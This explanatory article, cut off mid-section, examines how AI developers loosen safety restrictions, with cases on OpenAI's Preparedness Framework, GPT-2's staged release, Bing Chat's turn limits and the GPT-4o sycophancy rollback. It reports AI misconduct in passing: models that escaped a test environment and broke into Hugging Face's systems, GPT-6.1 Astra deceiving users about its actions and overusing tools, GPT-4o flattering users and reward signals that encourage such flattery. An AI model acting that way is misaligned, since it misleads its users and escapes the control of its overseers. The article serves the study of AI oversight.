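# When AI developers loosen their own safety restrictions: the cases, the evidence and the conditions

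## What safety restrictions are and how they come to be loosened

A safety restriction is a limit that an AI developer places on its own models to prevent harm. It can cover who may use a model, what they may do with it, which requests it will answer, when the developer may continue training it, or when the developer must withdraw it. The measure that carries out a restriction, such as an identity check or a filter, is called a safeguard or mitigation.

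Many of these restrictions are temporary. Developers tighten them when a model turns out more capable or less predictable than expected, and later loosen them, sometimes because of new evidence and sometimes under commercial pressure. The company that loosens a restriction usually wrote it, holds most of the evidence about it and earns money from the model it applies to. Outsiders therefore find it hard to tell whether a loosening is justified or just suits the company.

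### The kinds of restriction

An access limit restricts a model, or its riskier abilities, to approved users. For example, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers through which approved cyber defenders can use the company's more advanced capabilities. A usage rule governs what people may do with a model they already have access to. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, notes that the company bans political campaigning and lobbying with its tools.

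Refusals and filters apply to individual requests. A developer can train a model to decline requests for help with a biological weapon. In case that training fails, the developer can also add a classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones.

A hold on training restricts the developer itself. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and a score determines how it changes. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold longer, as it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

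Safety restrictions also include written policies, such as the Preparedness Framework, a published set of rules for deciding which safeguards a model needs and when.

Some of these restrictions are much easier for the public to see than others. Anyone can read a usage rule, and anyone with an account can test whether a model refuses a request. But a hold on training happens inside the company, and the public may learn that it has started or ended only if the company announces it.

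### Lifting, rolling back and revising

Lifting a restriction means removing or loosening one that is in force. A rollback withdraws a model update and returns users to an earlier version. A policy revision changes the written rule about which safeguards the company must have and when.

News reports often fail to distinguish these, partly because companies announce them together. The headline of Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) refers to an incident in which OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was adding monitoring and security requirements at the time and had not yet produced the new policy, though "rewrite its safety rules" may sound like a relaxation. The only restriction lifted in the story was the two-week training pause.

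A rollback usually makes a product safer, because developers rarely withdraw an update unless something has gone wrong with it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users excessively. But a rollback can make a product less safe if the update had also fixed an older fault, because that fault returns.

Lifting a restriction may leave people more exposed to harm, or no worse off if another safeguard now gives the same protection. Revisions can be harder to judge, because one document may tighten some restrictions and loosen others. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it made AI self-improvement, the ability of AI to speed up AI research, a separate category and stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework. The company still banned political campaigning with its products, but a model's power to persuade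 could no longer trigger the framework's rules on release.

OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the new version brought "stronger requirements". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by the outside critic AI Lab Watch, called the text "clearly better" than the old one, particularly on models that might cause harm of their own accord, but also "underspecified". It objected that the passages on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the document does not commit OpenAI to much. Both judgements seem right, since a policy can cover more dangers and still leave the company very free in how it deals with them.

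### Good reasons and suspect ones

Restrictions have drawbacks, and a developer can have sound reasons to loosen one, such as evidence that the danger is smaller than it looked. OpenAI explained in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for California and European Union rules, that it has treated models as over a danger threshold when it could not rule that out. A developer this cautious should expect some models to have stricter safeguards than they turn out to need, and it can properly loosen those safeguards if further testing shows they are unnecessary.

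Developers may also loosen a crude restriction because they have replaced it with a better safeguard. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says it then reviewed the stopped work item by item and let some of it resume under new controls. These controls were narrower than the blanket stop and held up less research. Whether they were as safe depends on how well the new isolation works, which has to be judged from evidence.

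The third good reason to loosen a restriction is that it blocks too much legitimate use. Computer security is the plainest example, because the skill of finding flaws helps people who want to repair them as well as people who want to break in. OpenAI expanded access for approved defenders on 10 August 2026, three days after it announced stricter controls on an unreleased model, Astra, over the same kind of ability. It argued that attackers will increasingly use AI and that defenders have less and less time to prepare. This argument justifies wider access only if the company can tell defenders from attackers and the help to defenders outweighs any help that reaches attackers.

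Outsiders suspect other motives, with some reason. A restriction immediately costs the developer money and slows its work. OpenAI wrote that its security work that summer had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. But if a developer loosens a restriction too early, much of the harm may fall on other people.

Critics most readily cite revenue as the motive for loosening restrictions. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, ahead of an expected stock-market listing. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and put the company's annualised revenue above $40 billion. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for each area of risk reported to its head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its story, so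 outsiders could not establish whether the team still existed, let alone whether money had influenced any change.

Competitors, customers and governments also put pressure on developers to loosen restrictions. A company that holds a model back while a competitor releases a similar one loses customers and may prevent little harm. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards in that situation, under certain conditions. Customers dislike refusals that get in the way of their work. Governments' requests are hard to turn down because governments both buy AI systems and write the laws that bind developers.

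A change can be both profitable and safe, so none of this proves a given decision wrong. The problem is that the company with the motive to loosen a restriction also holds the evidence and makes the decision.

### How a frontier safety policy works

Developers can respond to this problem by writing down in advance what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. Companies began publishing these documents, called frontier safety policies, in September 2023. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company has since dropped an earlier version's commitment to pause.

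Most of these policies link a threshold, an evaluation and a required safeguard. The threshold describes a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI concentrates on severe harm, by which it means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three fields (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two levels in each. In cybersecurity, a model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets is at the High level. The Critical level includes a model that can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them.

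To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that would indicate it has. It tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available tools, because a determined abuser would try to get past the refusals. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. It can follow up with slower work, such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to misuse the model. The finding reflects what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not the scores alone.

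A model at the High level must have safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level must also have them during development. For misuse, OpenAI must argue that users cannot draw the dangerous ability out of the model, that monitors will catch abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework doesn't define that phrase with a number.

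OpenAI applied these rules to Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It introduced stricter security controls and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was the first of its models to meet the threshold.

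This served the policy's purpose but followed its text only loosely. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI let the Astra work that satisfied its new controls continue, and it was up to OpenAI to decide whether those controls met a Critical standard. In 2025, the company had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, it still described a revision as future work.

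Developers can change these policies more easily than the word "commitment" suggests. By METR's count, all twelve policies included provisions for updates, while eight set conditions for halting development. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but each developer sets its own thresholds.

### Who decides

Under OpenAI's 2025 arrangement, an internal committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, first reviews the reports on a model's abilities and safeguards. It judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

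The advisory group has limited power. Leadership chooses its chair and appoints its members to one-year terms. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". For changes to the framework, too, the group makes a recommendation and leadership decides. The same executives therefore set the rules and decide whether a model satisfies them, and within this arrangement only the board can overrule them.

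OpenAI has promised somewhat more for its legal companion document. According to OpenAI's governance framework, it will put material changes before the board committee and publish them with its reasons within 30 days. For decisions about release, that document refers readers to the 2025 arrangement.

Other companies mostly leave the final decision to executives too. In the policies that METR collected, Microsoft gives it to executive officers or their delegates, Amazon to senior leadership, and Cohere to its chief scientist. Naver, a South Korean company, is unusual in giving it to the board or the board's risk committee.

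### Questions for any case

Six questions help in judging a decision to loosen a restriction, undo an update or rewrite a policy.

- What did the developer restrict, and for whom?
- What changed: a restriction in force, the version of the model that people use, or the written rule?
- On what evidence? It should bear on the danger that the restriction was meant to prevent. The most demanding form is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats as something still to work towards.
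- Who decided, and could anyone have stopped them?
- What could outsiders check? A company's summary of its own tests gives them little to go on. Access to the models and staff gives them more, and OpenAI began a trial of outside assessors working within the company in November 2026, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.
- Could the developer undo the step? It can switch a filter back on or narrow access again, though not undo harm done in the meantime. If it has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

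## Two early cases of step-by-step loosening: GPT-2 in 2019 and Bing Chat in 2023

Developers were loosening restrictions in stages before any of them had a frontier safety policy. In 2019 OpenAI released a text generator, GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months, holding back the larger ones at first. In 2023 Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its new chatbot, Bing Chat, and then raised the limit over three and a half months. Both cases are easier to follow than most later ones because each involves a single restriction.

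### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It can continue a passage for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full model because it worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure".

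The four versions of GPT-2 differ in their number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Larger versions tend to write more coherently. OpenAI released the version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, the one with 355 million in May and the one with 774 million in August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

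The fullest account of the reasoning is *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a report by OpenAI staff and outside partners. OpenAI meant to use what it learned from each smaller model to decide about the next, and to give researchers and the public time to adapt.

### The evidence behind each release

In May OpenAI published samples from all four sizes of GPT-2, together with a simple program for telling them from human writing. The program did worst on text from the largest model, which OpenAI was still withholding. When the models could pick any next word, the program was right 74% of the time for the largest model and 88% for the smallest, where guessing would score 50%. When OpenAI limited the models to the 40 most likely next words, the figures rose to 93% and 97%.

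In a study that accompanied the August release, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. In the post announcing the release of a larger model, OpenAI wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

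That post also put the accuracy of existing detectors in the low to mid 90s in percentage terms, but a working system would probably need 99.9% or more. The gap matters because most writing online is human. Suppose a website checks a million human posts and a thousand generated ones with a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds. The detector catches 950 generated posts and wrongly flags 50,000 human ones.

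For the November release, Kreps and McCain ran a survey without hand-picking the stories. They used each of the three larger models to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of one news article about a seized North Korean ship, then cleaned the text automatically. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The average combined rating, on a scale of 1 to 10, was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model.

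OpenAI said the small final gain made it more inclined to release the full model. The survey covered only one topic, and the difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more respondents. The full model's best stories also did better than the smaller model's best, which matters if a propagandist can choose what to post.

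More generally, a developer who judges each release by what it adds to the last one can take a long series of small steps without ever asking whether the total is acceptable. By this survey's measure, the August step was over three times as large as the November one. The survey report is dated October, when the 774-million-parameter model was already public.

The other findings were mostly worrying. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism further trained copies of GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing, including jihadist and white-supremacist texts. The copies quickly picked up each ideology's vocabulary and produced fairly consistent propaganda. In a small test, this training also made the output much harder for an existing detector to recognise. OpenAI's new detector had a detection rate of about 95% on the full model's text, but OpenAI did not think this was high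 enough to rely on the detector alone.

### What the search for misuse could find

Much therefore depended on OpenAI's statement that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". According to Solaiman and colleagues, the company looked for misuse by watching websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns, and by talking to security experts and to policymakers in defence and intelligence. It sorted possible abusers into people with few skills, people able to build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored ones.

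In its monitoring, OpenAI found people discussing misuse, especially just after the February publicity, and a few explicit public plans for it. Those involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. OpenAI found no sign that anyone was writing code to carry out such plans.

This is decent evidence about amateurs who discuss their plans in public. A criminal group working privately, or a government, would probably have gone undetected. The report concedes this about state-level actors and adds that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. OpenAI also could not reliably have found misuse by looking for generated text, because its detectors were too weak.

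Timing also limited the search for misuse. The public could not download the full model before November, so nobody outside a few research groups had much chance to misuse it. The 774-million-parameter model had been public for only two or three months by then, so a spam tool that took six months to build around it would not have been finished.

OpenAI's better argument for release was that other people could build the same thing. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and a group at Brown University had published a similar model. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy. This argument holds even if the model could cause harm, because it rests only on the claim that withholding the model no longer prevented much. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was keeping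 to its schedule partly to give the field a complete test case of staged release.

### Publicity stunt or useful practice

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers called the delay a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up, but did not settle whether the company should have withheld the model. The fast.ai essay *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release because its author thought that side had received little thoughtful input, though the author declined to say that OpenAI had been wrong.

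On the other side, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse what they released. Some developers followed OpenAI's example, including the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which released their news generator, GROVER, in stages.

EFF's complaint seems fair for February, when OpenAI had published very little evidence for its concern. It is weaker for November, because by then the delay had produced the surveys, the extremism study, a better detector and a template agreement for sharing unreleased systems with researchers. Under that agreement, OpenAI reviewed partners' papers before publication and could block them only on safety grounds.

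It is harder to tell whether any of this work affected the decision. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plans for the full model, but it did not say how serious either would have to be. Its partners then showed that GPT-2's text was convincing and that extremists could adapt the model, and OpenAI released the full model.

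### Bing Chat's turn limits

Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot attached to its search engine, as a limited preview in February 2023. Within days, some long conversations had gone badly wrong. The best known was with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the chatbot produced messages declaring love for Roose and claiming that he and his spouse did not love each other. According to GeekWire, Roose wrote that the exchange unsettled him so much that he could not sleep afterwards.

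Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, reported that the problems occurred in sessions of 15 or more questions and suggested two causes. A long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, with each turn consisting of one question and one reply. The company said that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

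Four days later, Microsoft began raising the cap of five. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* covered the first increase, and the technology site Neowin covered the later ones, starting with *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). Microsoft executives announced many of the increases on Twitter.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | What Microsoft said about the change | Source |
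|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Very long chats can confuse the model | Microsoft |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Users wanted longer chats back | Microsoft |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Part of a large update; planned since 21 February | Neowin |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 | Confirmed on Twitter, with no blog post | Neowin |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 | Mentioned in an apology for a fault | Neowin |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | "Steady progress with quality of experience" | Neowin |
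| 13 March | 15 | 150 | That week's release notes also mention room for longer conversations in one mode | Microsoft |
| 26 March | 20 | 200 | A weekend test "to see how things go", later made permanent | Neowin |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | "Good news"; release notes cite product feedback in general | Neowin |

Most of these statements are about what users wanted or how the product was progressing, with little about the fault that had led to the cap. By 13 March the limit was back at 15 turns, the length at which Microsoft had first noticed trouble, and by June it was 30.

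The higher limits may still have been safe, because Microsoft was changing the chatbot at the same time. It added a choice of tones, from precise to creative, and let the model take more text into account in creative mode. Microsoft also said in early March that it had improved behaviour that had "unnecessarily constrained responses" or made them seem defensive. But it did not publish the rate of bad replies in long conversations before and after these changes, which would have shown whether the higher limits were safe.

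Microsoft had at least some of the means to measure how changes to its safeguards affected Bing. *The new Bing* (2023), the company's paper on responsible AI, describes a system in which one program plays the user and talks to Bing, and GPT-4 labels the resulting conversations as harmful or not. Staff refined the labelling instructions until GPT-4 largely agreed with human labellers. The company says it updated these measurements whenever it changed a safeguard. The paper gives no results, and the harms it lists, such as harmful content and unsupported claims, do not clearly include a chatbot professing its love.

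Microsoft's explanation for why the fault had reached the public also drew criticism. When it first raised the cap, the company said that internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate sessions, and that the preview was meant to find them. Thurrott's *Microsoft Fiddles with Bing AI Chat Limits Again* called that claim disingenuous. Either way, the preview did find the problem, by exposing users to it.

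By February 2024 Microsoft had loosened the limit a long way but had never declared it unnecessary. It still listed the limit among the product's safeguards and said that it was evaluating other approaches.

### Steps that can be undone and steps that cannot

Microsoft ran Bing Chat on its own servers, so it could change the cap on chat length for everyone, in principle within minutes. On 6 March it accidentally cut the limit from eight turns per session to six, and a day later Neowin quoted a Microsoft executive saying that the limit was mostly back to normal. If the longer chats had gone wrong, Microsoft could have shortened them just as easily, though this would have annoyed users who had asked for more.

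OpenAI could not do this with GPT-2 once people had downloaded the weights. Hosting also gave Microsoft a much better chance of noticing problems, because conversations passed through its systems and users with access could test a long chat and post the result. OpenAI had to search public forums for signs of what people were doing with GPT-2 on their own computers.

A company that can see a problem quickly and reverse the change can reasonably act on less evidence. A weekend trial "to see how things go" is a defensible way to lengthen chats if somebody is watching, but a poor way to publish a model. OpenAI rightly offered far more evidence than Microsoft, but its staged schedule gave it control only over the next release. If criminals had started using the 774-million-parameter model in September, OpenAI could have held back the full version but could not have taken back the model they already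 had.

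## OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began flattering people so heavily that OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. Because OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers, it could reverse the change about as easily as Microsoft could shorten Bing's chats. OpenAI had not lifted any safeguard, but it had no test to enforce its written rule against flattery, and it released the update even though some of its testers thought something was off.

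### From release to rollback

OpenAI began sending out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" that would make GPT-4o "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's personality.

Many users disagreed at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) picked out a Reddit post whose author said ChatGPT had called an even worse business idea genius and recommended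 investing $30,000 in it.

Some of the behaviour was more dangerous than silly. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a rare bad effect could reach many of them.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

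### How OpenAI made and approved an update

In its short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI mainly blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". Sycophancy is the usual term in AI research for a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the truth. On 2 May, OpenAI published a much fuller review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title, compared the review to the postmortem that engineers write after an outage.

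To make an update, OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring each answer on a combination of reward signals. These include whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

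A model can learn to flatter users without anyone rewarding flattery on purpose, depending on how much weight OpenAI gives each signal. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total and user approval for the rest, the honest answer scores higher, 7.6 to 6.3. If the main signal counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4.

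Before the April update, OpenAI's engineers had tested several changes separately, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each looked like an improvement. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

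A finished candidate then went through several checks:

- Offline evaluations ran the model on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, chat and personality.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, mainly to track progress.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model to judge how it felt, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check".
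- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it.

### Why the testers' warning lost

Most of these checks favoured release. The offline evaluations generally looked good. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI put a handful of candidates with high scores for intelligence and safety into the live test. Users preferred the answers of one that staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

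OpenAI wrote that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that none had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some were more worried about its tone and style. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH off, and three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. In that case, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its review suggests, and its process failed to get that warning to whoever made the decision.

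OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users in the live test had liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The good results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win thumbs-ups and then judged it by a live test that counted them. If users tend to reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and testing, and testing it on more people would not correct that bias. The safety evaluations couldn't settle the matter either, because people whom ChatGPT encourages in bad decisions usually aren't malicious and may not ask for anything forbidden.

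OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Because OpenAI lacked one, the people who objected to HH had only an impression to weigh against several favourable numbers.

OpenAI did not say who made the decision, writing only that "we decided". The Times reported that Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT that year, was overseeing the update, but did not name who gave final approval. The company's Preparedness Framework would not have caught the problem, because flattery is not among the dangers it tracks.

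### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In the May review, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, includes sycophancy scores on a fixed set of prompts, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early live tests, the main model gave free users sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o did, and paying users 75% less often. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. If the same kind of scoring produced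 the test results, part of the improvement may come from GPT-5 learning to avoid what the scorer penalizes. That is probably not the whole explanation, because sycophancy also fell in live use, though OpenAI measured that too. In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

OpenAI did less well at announcing changes. Two entries in its release notes from June 2025, for a voice update and a new reasoning model, list limitations. The entries for several later changes to ChatGPT's style, including those of February, March and May 2026, list no known faults in the new behaviour. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened one model's thinking time, but the notes record this only in an entry dated 4 February, which adds that the company had cut a second setting by mistake. In March 2026 it changed another model to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…",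 so phrases that tempt people to keep chatting were evidently still reaching users.

The best evidence on blocking launches came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did not always tell users honestly what it had done, and it sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, took these details from the Wall Street Journal and added that the model had become less prone to laziness.

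So by 2026 OpenAI was willing to give up a launch over deception, which it had mainly just tracked in early 2025. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, it also introduced an alignment evaluation that can stop staff from using a model internally. These changes largely keep the promise. But a model that misreports its own actions is a bad product for anyone who relies on it, and customers would soon have complained. OpenAI would find it harder to hold back a model that people enjoy because it flatters them.

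The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" inside the company. According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Removing GPT-4o and bringing it back

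OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. It presented the change as a simplification, with one system choosing the right model for each question. Users complained that GPT-5 was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that complaints filled a question-and-answer session Altman held on Reddit. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

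On 12 August Altman announced a fuller return of GPT-4o, which all paying users would find in the menu without changing a setting (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*, 2025). VentureBeat quoted a promise of "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Altman later admitted that OpenAI had botched the launch of GPT-5 (Roytburg, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, 2025).

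The safety evidence weighed against this decision. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as the model replacing it. The company also acknowledged, in a post quoted by Futurism, that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". OpenAI's (2026) later account of the decision did not mention safety. The company explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

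One argument for bringing GPT-4o back is that abruptly removing a chatbot can distress people who are attached to it, while a gradual removal gives them time to adjust. But the people who most wanted GPT-4o back probably included some of those most dependent on it, which is a reason to watch them closely or add protections before restoring access. ChatGPT's later mental-health restrictions addressed part of this problem.

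OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It wrote that newer models offered the warmth and customisation that users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that is a share of all ChatGPT users, it understates the model's popularity, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers. It could also amount to hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI gave GPT-4o users 15 days' notice, whereas it later gave users of another old model, o3, 90 days.

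Again, OpenAI's stated reasons had nothing to do with safety, and its actions were consistent with them. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that developers could still build products on GPT-4o. If OpenAI had thought the model too dangerous to offer, it would have had to withdraw it from developers too, or explain why their products were safer than ChatGPT.

### Why a rollback needs less proof than a release

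Releasing the April update required good evidence that a new and largely unknown model would behave well with hundreds of millions of people, but withdrawing it required only reason to think that the previous version was better. The previous version had been in use for four weeks, and the new one had been available to all users for two days. Withdrawing the update would have temporarily deprived users of some improvements if the complaints were exaggerated, while keeping it would have exposed more people to harm each day if they were right. OpenAI was therefore justified in acting on complaints and early usage data without a sycophancy score to confirm them.

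OpenAI applied the same reasoning in June 2025 to o4-mini, a smaller model. It began rolling back a version it had deployed less than a week earlier to improve the length of the model's answers, after automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content. A developer can investigate the cause of such an increase after withdrawing the update.

The weakness in this argument is that a developer may not know the earlier version well. Wide use reveals only the faults that users notice and complain about, or that somebody is looking for. In April OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. The company could have gone back further, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI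 had again put performance ahead of fixing a known problem with flattery, though the problem was milder this time.

OpenAI adjusted GG's system prompt to make it less flattering, but by the company's own account, such instructions affect a model's answers less than further training does. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. They did not sort the cases by version, so nobody can tell from them how much harm GG did.

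A rollback needs less proof than a release only if the old version is better, or at least not known to be worse, on the danger in question. When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August after users rejected its replacement, it had already measured sycophancy in both models, and GPT-4o was clearly worse. Restoring it was therefore closer to releasing a model with a known fault than to a rollback, and required the evidence a release would need, such as how often the model gave harmful answers to the people likely to choose it.

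A developer can test a model for sycophancy right after a rollback, once the urgent work is done. OpenAI published GPT-4o's sycophancy score in August 2025, more than three months after the rollback, as a baseline to show how much GPT-5 had improved.

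## ChatGPT's limits on mental-health and adult conversations

In the months after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI made ChatGPT more cautious with people in distress. In October 2025, Sam Altman said the company had reduced the danger enough to relax those limits. He also said it would let verified adults have erotic conversations, a feature OpenAI has never launched. Two weeks after his announcement, the company published data on the mental-health problem.

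### Why OpenAI tightened ChatGPT

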